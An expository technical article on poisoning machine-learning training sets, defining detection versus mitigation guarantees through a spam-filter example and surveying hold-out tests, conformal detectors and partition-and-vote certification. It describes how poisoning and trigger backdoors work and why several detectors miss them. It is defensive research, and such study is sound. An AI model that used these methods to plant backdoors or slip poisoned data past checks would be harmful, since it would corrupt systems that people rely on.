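# Detecting a Poisoned Training Set versus Learning Correctly from It: Definitions and Guarantees

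## Training sets, learners and poisoning attacks

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. The attacker inserts or modifies examples before the model is trained, and does not alter the finished model. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the earliest known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. It also lists real-world cases. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter. In another case, someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to the VirusTotal service until it misclassified the whole family.

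A defender who trains a model on outside data may want to detect when someone has poisoned the training set (detection) and to learn a correct model whether or not someone has (mitigation). Mitigation can be possible without detection, and explaining this precisely requires a few definitions from learning theory, statistics and cryptography.

### Learning from a clean set

The usual starting point is the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) define it as follows in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* An unknown distribution D produces inputs, such as the emails a company might receive. An unknown rule c, the target concept, gives each input its correct label, +1 or −1. A training set consists of n independent draws from D, each with its correct label. The learning algorithm takes this set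 and returns a hypothesis h, a function that labels every possible input (in everyday terms, the model). The error of h is the probability that h and c disagree on a fresh draw from D.

An algorithm PAC-learns ("probably approximately correct") a class of concepts if, for every concept in the class and every distribution D, it returns a hypothesis with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. "Approximately" refers to the allowed error ε, and "probably" refers to the allowed failure probability δ, which is needed because a random sample may not represent D well. Sample complexity is the number of examples the algorithm needs to meet this guarantee.

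Suppose a program gives every email a suspicion score, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an email is spam exactly when it scores 0.5 or more. The defender knows that some cut-off separates spam from the rest but not where it lies. A simple learner puts the cut-off at the lowest-scoring spam in the training set. On clean data this cut-off is never too low, and the error exceeds 5% only if no training email scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Each email misses that band with probability 0.95, so all n miss it with probability 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 1% at n = 90, so 90 examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Halving the permitted error to 2.5% with the same δ requires 182 examples.

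For richer classes, the number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For cut-offs, d is 1. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) restates the standard bounds. On the order of (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples suffice, and in the worst case every learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε. The number of examples therefore grows only logarithmically with 1/δ, but roughly in proportion to 1/ε. These bounds cover only the number of examples, and finding a good hypothesis may still take an impractical amount of computing.

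### How an attacker can corrupt the set

Adding a single email with score 0 and the label "spam" to the spam learner's training set lowers the cut-off to 0, so the filter flags every email and its error is 50%. Other learners would hardly be affected by the same example, so any guarantee has to specify both the learner and what the attacker may do.

In the most demanding model, the attacker reads the whole clean set, then chooses which examples to replace and what to replace them with. Learning theorists call this nasty noise and statisticians call it strong contamination. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, treat them as the same model. A rate η limits how many of the n examples the attacker can replace. Blanc and Valiant cap the number at ηn, while Blanc and colleagues let it vary like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that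 lands heads with probability η. Either way, the attack size k is about ηn.

Malicious noise gives the attacker less choice. The attacker gets the option to replace each example with probability η, independently of the others, and knows the earlier examples but not the later ones.

In the additive model, the attacker only picks a second distribution D′, and every example then comes independently from the mixture (1 − η)D + ηD′. Statisticians usually call this Huber contamination, but the MIT lecture notes by Bahng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust Statistics*, use Huber's name for the strong model, so the term can mean either one. More restricted attackers can change only labels or, in what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, only inputs.

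The damage an attacker can do depends heavily on whether it can remove training examples. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) describes malicious noise as roughly the power to add points, and corruption of a chosen fraction as the power to add and remove them. Suppose an attacker wants a spam email with score 0.52 to get through the filter. Among 90 training emails, about two will be spam scoring between 0.50 and 0.52. A nasty attacker, which chooses the emails it corrupts, can replace those two with other emails and move the cut-off above 0.52. Under malicious noise at η = 0.05, the attacker can replace both with probability 1 in 400, and adding emails cannot raise this learner's cut-off.

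Whether the noise is nasty or malicious makes little difference to a learner with unlimited computing time. It can search the whole class for the concept that disagrees with the fewest examples, and its error will be of order η in both models. The best error that deterministic rules can reach is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise. When η is 5%, these are 5.3% and 10%.

For efficient (polynomial-time) algorithms, the answer depends on whether D is fixed in advance. Blanc and colleagues prove that if a class is efficiently learnable under malicious noise for every D, it is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same noise rate, with error only slightly above ε(1 − η) + η. They also prove that this can fail when D is fixed in advance, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). Under that assumption, for any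 ratio r, however large, there is a class that an efficient learner can learn under malicious noise at rate η, but that no efficient learner can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

Blanc and colleagues construct a class in which the labels of some inputs encode a secret key, and the key determines the labels of the other inputs. The malicious attacker can spoil a bit of the key only by adding an example that contradicts a genuine one, and the contradiction shows that the bit is unreliable. The nasty attacker can flip the bit without creating a contradiction. An error-correcting code can recover the key when many bits are marked as missing, but not when a few are flipped. They acknowledge that the class is artificial, and the result does not predict how spam filters will behave. It shows that the number of altered examples can matter less than whether the learner can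 detect the alterations.

An adaptive attacker sees the sample before corrupting it, while an oblivious attacker has to commit beforehand. Blanc and Valiant prove that a defender can remove the adaptive attacker's advantage by collecting a larger set and training on a random part of it. Their bound on the larger set grows with n⁴, so the result mostly shows what is possible in principle. They also show that some growth is unavoidable, by giving an estimation task that needs about √m examples against an oblivious attacker who deletes data and about m against an adaptive one.

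### Three kinds of damage

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses the same classification.

An indiscriminate attack raises the overall error, as the email with score 0 did. NIST calls this an availability attack and notes that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal it, because the model gets so much worse.

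A targeted attack tries to cause a wrong answer on one or a few chosen inputs. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) defines it as a game. A training set and one further example (x, y) are drawn from D. The attacker sees both and modifies up to a fraction η of the set. The learner wins if its hypothesis gives x the label y, regardless of its overall error. In the spam case, the swap that lets the 0.52 email through leaves a cut-off near 0.53 on average, so the error is about 3%, within the 5% that the defender asked for.

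A backdoor acts only on inputs that carry a trigger. According to NIST, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images in 2017 and changed the labels of those images, after which the classifier mislabelled any image with the patch. In Kaneko's definition, a function V has V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 if it is not. A backdoored model behaves normally where V(x) = 0 and gives the attacker's chosen output where V(x) = 1, with a small error rate in each case. A model that gives the attacker's output on every input is not backdoored under this definition, because it doesn't behave normally where V(x) = 0. The attacker also has to get the trigger into the inputs at prediction time, and NIST knows of no other attack that needs control of both training and test data.

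A classifier that only applies a single cut-off to the score cannot contain a backdoor. Suppose instead that the learner can also use the presence of some odd phrase, and that the attacker adds high-scoring emails that contain the phrase and are labelled "harmless". If emails from D never contain the phrase, the learner can pick up this exception without increasing its error under D. The PAC guarantee still holds, but any spammer who knows the phrase can use it to get past the filter. A definition of "a bad model" therefore has to specify the inputs on which the model must be good.

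### Telling two distributions apart

Whether a defender can notice an attack depends on how different the altered data look. One measure of this difference is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. For a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time, the distance is 0.1, the difference between their probabilities of heads. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap.

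Bahng and Zhang give an equivalent reading that suits poisoning better. One can link the tosses of the two coins so that they disagree only 10% of the time. An attacker who turns a fifth of a fair coin's tails into heads changes about one toss in ten and makes the record look exactly like an honest record of the biased coin. In general, an oblivious attacker with rate η can replace D by any distribution within total variation distance η. Bahng and Zhang show that once η reaches one half, nobody can estimate even the mean of an arbitrary distribution, because the attacker can mix two candidates half and half and produce the same data whichever is the true one.

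The distance of 0.1 is for a single toss, and the two coins become easier to tell apart with more tosses. Over 1,000 tosses, a rule that calls the coin biased at 550 heads or more is wrong less than once in a thousand times, whether the coin is fair or biased. A defender who knows that the original coin was fair will therefore almost always catch the attacker. But if the original could have been either coin, the defender learns only that the record looks like tosses of a 60% coin, and more tosses do not help show whether it was poisoned.

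Total variation distance also does not account for computing time, so two distributions can be far apart even if nobody could check the event that separates them in practice. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable when no efficient algorithm can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing, meaning an advantage that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. The standard example is a pseudorandom function, in which a short secret key selects a function whose outputs are computationally indistinguishable from coin tosses.

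Suppose a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key assigns one-bit labels to 1,000 different inputs. At most 2¹²⁸ patterns of labels can occur, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for coin tosses, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is almost exactly 1, and anyone with unlimited time could tell them apart by trying every key. If the function is secure, an efficient algorithm has only a negligible advantage over guessing. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, also use computational indistinguishability to define an undetectable backdoor, which requires, among other things, that efficient algorithms cannot distinguish honestly trained classifiers from backdoored ones.

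### The defender's two questions

A detector is an algorithm that accepts or rejects a training set based on whether it judges the set to be poisoned. A mitigation procedure has to return an accurate model from a possibly poisoned set, but need not say whether anybody tampered with it. The names defense by detection (DbD) and defense by mitigation (DbM) come from *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025). The definitions in that paper concern adversarial inputs to an already trained model, and the versions for training sets are adapted from them.

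The two questions have different answers for the spam filter. Suppose the attacker replaces every training email that scores between 0.50 and 0.52 with a fresh, correctly labelled one from outside that band. About one clean set in six (0.98⁹⁰ ≈ 0.16) has no email in the band, and the altered set is indistinguishable from one of these. A detector that wrongly rejects 1% of clean sets can therefore reject the altered set at most about 6% of the time, however much computing power it has. Yet the simple learner, run unchanged on the altered set, still returns a filter with an average error of about 3%.

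## What a detector of poisoned training sets must do

A useful definition of a detector has to limit both missed attacks and false alarms, because a detector can avoid every missed attack by rejecting all training sets, or every false alarm by accepting them all. Gluch and Goldwasser's three-round game provides a model for such a definition.

### The three-round game

The game takes place within a learning task, which is a collection of possible situations. Each situation consists of a data distribution D and an error function h, where h(x, y) is 0 if y is a valid answer to the input x and 1 otherwise. The defender and the attacker know which situations are possible, but they can learn which one they are in only by drawing examples from D. The spam filter fits this description if both know that some cut-off separates spam from the rest but neither knows at first where it is.

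In round one, the defender trains a model f and sends it to the attacker, and may keep some private notes. In round two, the attacker sends the defender a batch of inputs. In round three, the defender's detection algorithm examines the batch and outputs a bit b, where b = 1 means the batch is suspicious. Each algorithm has a limit on the number of examples it may draw (K_Train, K_Detect and K_Attack), and the trainer's limit is the largest.

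A successful defense by detection (DbD) must be correct, complete, and sound. Correctness requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, f has error at most ε on D. Completeness requires that the defender flags a batch drawn honestly from D with probability at most δ. Soundness requires that, for every efficient attacker, with probability at least 1 − δ, either f makes errors on at most a fraction ε of the batch or the defender flags it (b = 1). In a defense by mitigation (DbM), the defender also returns its own answers in round three, and soundness applies to those answers instead of f's.

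Soundness in this sense allows strange inputs to pass without an alarm as long as f answers them correctly, so the defender doesn't have to notice the attacker. The alarm applies to the whole batch. In a similar definition that Goldwasser and other researchers proposed in 2020, the learner could decline to answer individual inputs. Gluch and Goldwasser show that the two definitions are essentially equivalent. To convert between them, one can flag a batch when the learner declines too many of its inputs, or decline every input in a flagged batch.

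### From inputs to training sets

Głuch and Goldwasser's April 2025 abstract limits both definitions to prediction time, and the publication list on Głuch's website contains no version for training sets. The definitions below therefore adapt theirs to training sets.

The main change is that the attacker now acts before training. A clean set S of n correctly labelled examples comes from D. The attacker reads S, changes at most k of the examples and gives the result, S′, to the defender. The defender also has a trusted sample T of m further examples from D, which the attacker has neither seen nor changed. The detector, Det, takes S′ and T and returns "accept" or "reject". If it accepts, the defender runs the ordinary learner A on S′ and uses the resulting model, A(S′).

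Completeness concerns sets that nobody has altered:

Pr[Det(S, T) = accept] ≥ 1 − δ

Soundness against tampering concerns any alteration, whatever its effect:

Pr[Det(S′, T) = reject, or S′ = S] ≥ 1 − δ

Soundness against harm concerns the model that the defender would end up with:

Pr[Det(S′, T) = reject, or err(A(S′)) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here err is the error on fresh examples from D. All three conditions must hold for every situation in the task, and the two soundness conditions must also hold for every attacker that changes at most k examples. The probabilities are over the draws of S and T and any random choices by the attacker, the detector or the learner. A defender who minds false alarms more than missed attacks, or the reverse, can use a different δ in each line.

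Soundness against harm translates the original condition more closely, because that condition is about errors too. It is also the weaker requirement, provided that the ordinary learner A learns well from clean data. Suppose A returns a bad model from a clean set with probability at most δ, and the detector is sound against tampering. A bad model can get past the detector in two ways. Either the attacker altered the set and the detector missed it, or the attacker left the set alone and A still returned a bad model. Each has probability at most δ, so the detector is sound against harm with 2δ in place of δ.

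The training-set definition does not need a separate correctness requirement, because completeness and soundness against harm already imply one. Completeness means that the detector accepts a clean set with probability at least 1 − δ. Soundness against harm, applied to a clean set, means that with probability at least 1 − δ the detector rejects the set or the ordinary learner returns a good model. Together, these conditions imply that the learner returns a good model from a clean set with probability at least 1 − 2δ. If a learner fails on clean data with probability more than 2δ, no detector for it can be both complete and sound against harm.

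Other parts of learning theory also use the condition "reject or be accurate". *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) defines PAC verification, in which a verifier with a few examples of its own learns with the help of an untrusted prover. If the prover is honest, the verifier must, with high probability, accept and return a hypothesis whose error is within ε of the best in the class. If the prover is malicious and has unlimited computing power, the verifier must either reject or return a hypothesis that meets the same error bound. A poisoned training set is similar to help from a malicious prover, except that the detector defined here has a fixed learner and cannot question the attacker.

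### What the detector may know, and what the attacker may know

The definition includes a trusted sample because examining a data set alone cannot establish that it is clean. In the two-coin example, a tampered record of a fair coin looked exactly like an honest record of a biased one. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes a less artificial attack, which changes how often two features occur together without changing how often each occurs. In a set of portraits, for example, the attacker could make smiles and glasses appear together more often without changing the number of either. The paper concludes that defences which examine only the training set will likely fail, and that a defender needs outside information or strong assumptions about which features belong together. For the control of machines from recorded data, *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*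 (2026) proves that poisoning cannot be detected with certainty from the poisoned record alone.

The trusted examples must be clean. *SAGE* (2026) cites experiments on five representative defences that compare suspect data with a supposedly clean base set. Their performance collapsed when an attacker poisoned less than 1% of the base set. One defence did worse than random guessing with a single poisoned image among 100. A defender who sets aside part of the downloaded data therefore does not have a trusted sample in the sense of the definition.

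Soundness must hold for every attacker, including those who know the detector's code. In *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2020) show why this matters for a standard statistical test. Their detector compares a safe set with an unknown one and decides whether both came from the same distribution. The Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the values in two samples, can miss a large difference even though it seems suited to this task. They drew a million values from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 3, and another million that were all either −15 or 15. The test gave a p-value of 0.99, which means it found no sign of a difference.

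Their remedy is to pass both samples through secret random polynomials before each test, so that the attacker cannot predict them, and then combine the results. In simulations with 50 values per sample and nine polynomials, the combined p-values for poisoned samples stayed close to zero, while honest samples were not significantly affected. The definition above allows this secrecy, since the attacker does not see the detector's random choices. However, the attacker supplied every value in the poisoned samples, so these simulations give little evidence about an attacker who changes 1% of a set. The method also has no proof covering all attackers, and Cheng and colleagues found that some polynomials stop helping when the poisoned values are very extreme.

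### Hard cases for the definitions

Suppose the attacker replaces one training email with another honest, correctly labelled draw from D. The altered set S′ has the same distribution as S, so the detector cannot tell them apart, even with a trusted sample. Completeness says the detector rejects S with probability at most δ, so it must also reject S′ with probability at most δ. But soundness against tampering requires it to reject S′ with probability at least 1 − δ. Both conditions can hold only if δ is at least one half, and a detector can achieve δ = 1/2 by tossing a coin.

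Completeness and full soundness against tampering are therefore incompatible even when k = 1 and the attacker has drawn only one example of its own. A defender who kept a cryptographic hash of the original file would notice the swap, but only by checking the file against a record, not by judging the data. Without such a record, the defender has to accept a weaker guarantee, such as detecting only attacks that make the data look sufficiently different from D. Soundness against harm does not conflict with completeness here, because a learner that works on honest draws also works on this set.

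About 1% of clean sets of 90 emails, which nobody has altered, are unusual enough to lead the simple spam learner to a filter with an error above 5%. A detector that is sound against harm should reject these sets. Completeness permits this because it allows the detector to reject a small fraction δ of clean sets, but when δ is 1%, these sets account for almost all the rejections allowed. An alarm from this kind of detector is therefore a reason not to train on the set, but poor evidence that somebody tampered with it.

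Attacks on a single test input are harder to fit in. The attacker who emptied the band between 0.50 and 0.52 to let one spam email through left the filter with an average error of about 3%. With ε at 5%, soundness against harm usually lets such a set pass, and rightly so under the definition. To count this attack as harm, the definition has to include the target, as the game in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* does. If (x, y) is the example that the attacker wants to spoil, the condition becomes:

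Pr[Det(S′, T) = reject, or A(S′) labels x as y] ≥ 1 − δ

The detector does not know x. Suppose the target is a random email from D, and the attacker may replace two of the 90 training emails with correctly labelled ones. The attack succeeds exactly when the target is spam and at most two training emails score between 0.50 and the target's score. That happens for about 3 targets in 91, or 3.3%. Without an attack, the filter gets 1 in 91 wrong. Whether the condition holds on average therefore depends on δ. If the attacker can instead choose the target and picks the email that scores 0.52, the condition fails badly. As the previous section showed, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% can catch that attack at most about 6% of the time.

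The last difficult case is a set that harms only a learner the defender does not use. The email with score 0 and the label "spam" ruins the simple spam learner's filter, but it hardly affects a learner that picks the cut-off with the fewest mistakes on the training set. If the defender uses this second learner, the detector may accept or reject the set, because soundness against harm applies only to sets that harm the defender's learner and completeness applies only to clean sets.

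A verdict of "accept" therefore applies only to the learner used in the test. A data provider who tests a set with one learner and publishes it as safe has given no guarantee to customers who use another. To cover them, the provider would need a detector that accepts a set only if every learner in some stated family returns a good model from it. This can matter in practice because, as Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) note in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, some attackers need full access to a trained reference model and can attack only very similar models.

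### The hold-out test

The most obvious detector runs the ordinary learner on the suspect set, tests the resulting model on the m trusted examples, and rejects the set if the model makes too many mistakes.

Suppose m = 90 and the detector rejects at the first mistake. A model with error above 5% gets each trusted example right with probability below 0.95, so it passes with probability below 0.95⁹⁰, which is just under 1%. This bound holds whatever the attacker did, because the trusted examples are independent of the attack. The test is therefore sound against harm with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 for any attack size k up to n, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

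This test falls short on completeness because it rejects too many clean training sets. A model with an error of only 0.1% makes at least one mistake on 90 examples about 9% of the time (1 − 0.999⁹⁰ ≈ 0.086). The spam learner, trained on 90 clean emails, fails the test half the time, which makes the detector of little use. It fails exactly when the lowest-scoring spam among all 180 emails, training and trusted together, is one of the trusted ones.

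The defender can fix this by allowing some mistakes and using more trusted examples. With 130 examples and one permitted mistake, a model with 5% error still passes less than 1% of the time, and a model with 0.1% error now fails only about 0.8% of the time. Good models with 1% error are harder to tell from bad ones, but with 350 trusted examples and up to eight permitted mistakes, bad models pass and good models fail less than 1% of the time.

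The threshold works only if the ordinary learner's error on clean data is noticeably lower than the error at which the defender must reject the training set. The spam learner needs 459 training emails to have an error of at most 1% with probability 99%. The defender then rejects at most about 2% of clean sets, counting both those that produce a filter with error above 1% and those whose filter is good but does badly on the test by chance.

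The guarantee weakens if an attacker can try repeatedly. If the detector tests each bad set against fresh trusted examples and each set has a 1% chance of passing, the attacker has an even chance of getting at least one through in 69 attempts. Reusing the same trusted examples saves data, but the attacker may then learn something about them from the detector's verdicts. The defender has to decide in advance how many sets the guarantee should cover and make δ correspondingly smaller.

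Hold-out testing also requires the defender to recognise mistakes. If each input has one correct label, as in spam filtering, the defender can compare the model's answer with the trusted label. But in tasks with many valid answers, such as writing text, an answer that differs from the trusted one may still be good. The defender would then need the error function h, or someone who can evaluate it.

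Even for classification, the hold-out test misses targeted attacks and backdoors, because it measures average error on ordinary inputs. A targeted attacker's chosen input will almost never be in the trusted sample. If one honest input in 10,000 carries a backdoor's trigger, the chance that 90 trusted examples include one is about 0.9%. Even if they include one, the resulting mistake looks like an ordinary error. If honest inputs never carry the trigger, a larger trusted sample does not help.

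*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) points out that a backdoor attacker wants the model to remain accurate on clean images, both to avoid suspicion and to make the defender more likely to deploy it. According to Esfandiari and colleagues, many poisoning attacks leave performance on validation data unchanged, and some trigger attacks succeed nearly 98% of the time after altering as little as 0.1% of the training set. To catch a trigger attack with a hold-out test, the defender would have to know or guess the trigger and test on inputs that carry it.

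### A published test for poisoned sets

Esfandiari and colleagues have published the closest match to the detector defined here, and it targets trigger attacks. In their definition, the attacker selects k of the n examples, applies a possibly random change to their inputs and labels, and puts them back. The definition excludes attackers who add new examples.

The test builds on conformal prediction, which takes any score of how odd an example looks compared with a given collection and uses it to define a set of normal examples. If the collection and a fresh example come from the same source, and their order carries no information, the fresh example lands in the 95% normal set at least 95% of the time. With two clean collections, a fresh example should land in both normal sets about 90% of the time or more. A clearly lower rate suggests that the two collections don't come from the same source.

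The paper multiplies 0.95 by 0.95 to get 90.25%, assuming that the two collections are independent when each includes the same fresh example. Strictly, that cannot be true unless the fresh example is fixed in advance. The result barely changes without this assumption, because adding the two 5% failure rates still gives a minimum of 90%.

Esfandiari and colleagues conclude that a polynomial-time algorithm can recognise every effective attack of this kind with better-than-chance probability, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. In their experiments on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs, the test's rate of missed attacks was 1.2% higher than the best earlier method's, and its false-alarm rate was 0.4% lower. On the CIFAR image collection, both rates were slightly lower than the earlier method's.

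The word "effective" makes this a guarantee about harm, and it covers the backdoors that a hold-out test misses. But "better than guessing" is a far weaker requirement than soundness with a small δ. For example, against the attack that empties the band between 0.50 and 0.52, a detector that rejects whenever the band is empty catches every altered set but also rejects 16% of clean ones. It would be right 92% of the time if half of all sets were altered, but if only one set in a thousand were altered, only about one in 160 of the sets it rejected would be an altered one.

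### Judging the model instead of the set

An older definition in Lukas and Kerschbaum measures success in the same averaged way. Their detectability game begins with two training sets of equal size, one clean and one containing some poisoned images. The game's organiser trains a model on each and tosses a fair coin to choose one. The detector receives that model and r trusted images with correct labels, and must classify the model as clean or poisoned. Its score is the probability of being right, so a detector that always answers "clean" scores 50%.

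The detector in this game has no access to the training set. The paper's own method first repairs a copy of the suspect model using the trusted images. For each class, it then searches for a pattern that makes the suspect model output that class while the repaired copy still classifies correctly. A pattern that works much better on the suspect model than on the copy is a sign of a backdoor. This search can succeed where a hold-out test fails because it compares two models and does not need the trusted images to contain the trigger.

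Judging the training set is never harder in principle than judging the model, because a defender who holds the set and knows the learner can always train a model and judge that. Judging the model can be harder. If the learner picks the cut-off with the fewest mistakes, the email with score 0 labelled "spam" may have no effect on the finished filter, although it is plain to see in the training set. Judging the model still has practical advantages when the defender has received only the model or the set is too large to inspect. Lukas and Kerschbaum cite an attack on CLIP, a model that links images and text, in which 400 poisoned pairs among 400 million were enough to plant a backdoor.

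The game also differs from both kinds of soundness in what counts as a correct answer. A model trained on poisoned images counts as poisoned even if it did not learn the backdoor, which resembles soundness against tampering. But the game fixes one attack procedure in advance, so a score of 95% against that procedure does not show how well the detector would do against an attacker who had studied the detector.

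## What a mitigation procedure must do, and how its guarantee differs

A mitigation procedure receives the same things as a detector, the suspect set S′ and possibly a trusted sample T, but it has to return a model every time. Call that model Mit(S′, T). The main requirement is that, for every situation in the task and every attacker that changes at most k examples,

Pr[err(Mit(S′, T)) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

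An attacker may also change nothing, so this bound covers clean sets too. But it would allow a procedure that does as badly on clean sets as on poisoned ones. A second condition limits the price of protection when nobody has touched the set:

Pr[err(Mit(S, T)) ≤ ε₀] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε₀ is smaller than ε and should be close to the error that the ordinary learner reaches on clean data.

For the spam filter, the learner that picks the cut-off with the fewest mistakes on the training set meets the main requirement if the set is large enough. Suppose the attacker changes one email (k = 1). The true cut-off makes at most one mistake on S′, so the chosen cut-off also makes at most one there, and at most two on the original clean set. Its error can exceed 5% only if at most two clean emails scored within 0.05 above the true cut-off, or at most two within 0.05 below it. With 182 training emails, the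 probability of this is just under 1%. The simple learner needs 90 emails for the same ε and δ, but its guarantee fails if the attacker changes even one.

The original DbM, by Gluch and Goldwasser, is more lenient in that it lets the defender either answer correctly or raise an alarm. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a later version of the same paper, keeps that option for defenders who do extra work after seeing the inputs. The training-set definition used here removes the alarm to make the difference between detection and mitigation as clear as possible.

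Mitigation is trivial if the trusted sample is large enough to learn from. A defender with 90 trusted emails can throw the suspect set away and train on those. For the same reason, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) requires that repairing a finished model that may contain a backdoor be more efficient than learning from scratch. It also requires the repaired model to be essentially the same whether or not the original contained a backdoor. A bound on average error does not guarantee this, because it still allows backdoors and targeted mistakes. To cover targeted attacks, the definition of mitigation needs the same condition on the target's label as the definition of detection.

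### Partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that works with almost any learner and needs no trusted sample. The defender uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number, to assign every training example to one of, say, 25 parts, and trains one classifier on each part. Each new input gets the label that the most classifiers vote for.

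The hash depends only on the example, so inserting or deleting one example alters one part and therefore at most one vote. If the defender instead cut the file into 25 consecutive blocks, one example inserted at the top would push others across every boundary and could affect all 25 classifiers. Training also has to be deterministic, or the votes could change for other reasons, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each part and fix the random seeds.

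Suppose that 18 classifiers label an email as spam and 7 label it as harmless. At worst, each insertion or deletion turns one spam vote into a harmless vote, which narrows the gap by two. After five changes the vote is still 13 to 12 for spam, but a sixth could make it 12 to 13. In general, if the winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the answer is safe against

⌊(v₁ − v₂)/2⌋

insertions or deletions. The number is one lower if the gap is even and the runner-up would win a tie. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because it deletes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different part. The 18–7 vote therefore withstands two replacements but not necessarily three.

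The defender sees only the suspect set, so these votes reflect any attack that has already happened. The guarantee still applies, because turning the suspect set back into the clean one takes as many insertions and deletions as the attack did. If that number is at most five, the clean set would have produced the same answer. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, also stress that the method does not assume a clean training set.

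The defender can't tell from the vote whether an attack took place. Suppose the defender has 2,250 emails and the hash puts 90 in each of 25 parts. If the set is clean, about 18 of the 25 simple spam learners will label an email with score 0.514 as spam, because the other parts happen to contain no spam that scores that low. An 18–7 split is normal for this email, but it could also result from an attacker corrupting five parts to narrow a 23–2 split.

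In the same example, each classifier is a cut-off, so voting amounts to using the median of the 25 cut-offs. On clean data, the median has an average error of about 0.8%, compared with about 0.04% for the simple learner trained on all 2,250 emails. But one email with score 0 and the label "spam" raises the simple learner's error to 50%. After ten insertions or deletions, the median's error can exceed 5% only if at least three of the clean parts had no email with a score between 0.50 and 0.55, which has a probability of about 0.2%. The vote therefore meets the main requirement with k = 5 replacements, ε = 5% and δ = 1%.

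The tradeoff can be much worse on real images. An answer can be safe against at most half as many changes as there are parts, so stronger guarantees require more parts with less data in each. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi guaranteed the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions. This takes over 1,000 parts, each with fewer than 60 digits on average. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 photographs, their guarantee covered only nine changes, and on the GTSRB traffic signs it covered 20.

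The guarantees improve if the attacker can change only labels. The hash can then ignore the label, so a flipped label affects one part instead of two, and every classifier can learn from all the unlabelled images. This let Levine and Feizi guarantee half of the answers against more than 600 flipped labels on MNIST, more than 300 on CIFAR-10 and 176 on GTSRB. Learners that need less data also improve the guarantees. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) doubled the guaranteed number of changes on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB without losing accuracy, just by training on different artificial variations of the images.

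### Guarantees for single answers

The number five in the spam example is a certificate, a lower bound on the number of changes an attacker needs to alter one particular answer. It shows that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. As *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* points out, a classifier that ignores the training set and always gives the same label is perfectly stable. At the other extreme, *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) notes that any learner can trivially attach a certificate of zero to every answer.

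A defender can turn stability guarantees into an accuracy guarantee by counting only the answers that are both correct and stable. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) defines certified correctness at budget b as the probability that an answer is correct and has a certificate of at least b. If this probability is 95%, no attack within the budget can push the error above 5%, even if the attacker chooses a different attack for each input. Wang and colleagues observe that guarantees for single inputs are easy to convert into guarantees about averages, while the reverse is difficult. But the defender needs correct labels from a trusted source to measure certified correctness, and cannot determine from a certificate alone whether the answer for a new email is right.

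For each input x, a learner in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* returns a label y and a level η. It certifies that y is correct as long as the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction η of the training set and the true rule belongs to the class the learner is considering. A negative η means that the learner gives no guarantee for that input. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) describes this as a generalisation of a 1988 model by Rivest and Sloan, which dealt only with clean data.

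The learner certifies the label y for x at level η if every rule in the class that disagrees with at most a fraction η of the suspect set gives x the label y. The true rule must be among these, because it can disagree only with examples the attacker has corrupted. The learner can check whether the rules agree by adding copies of x to the training set with one label, searching for the rule with the fewest mistakes, and then repeating this with the other label. If these rules disagree on x, no learner can do much better, because an attacker within the budget could have made either rule look like the true one.

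For a spam filter with 90 training emails and a budget of two changes, the learner considers every cut-off that makes at most two mistakes. It can certify "spam" for any email that scores at least as high as the third-lowest spam, and "harmless" for any that scores no higher than the third-highest harmless email. On a clean set, about 6.6% of new emails score between these two and get no guarantee for this budget.

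This deals with the attack on the email that scores 0.52, an attack that detectors mostly miss. Once the attacker has emptied the band between 0.50 and 0.52, the target scores below every spam in the set and above every harmless email, so the learner gives no guarantee for it. The attacker can still prevent a guarantee for this email, but cannot make the filter certify the wrong label.

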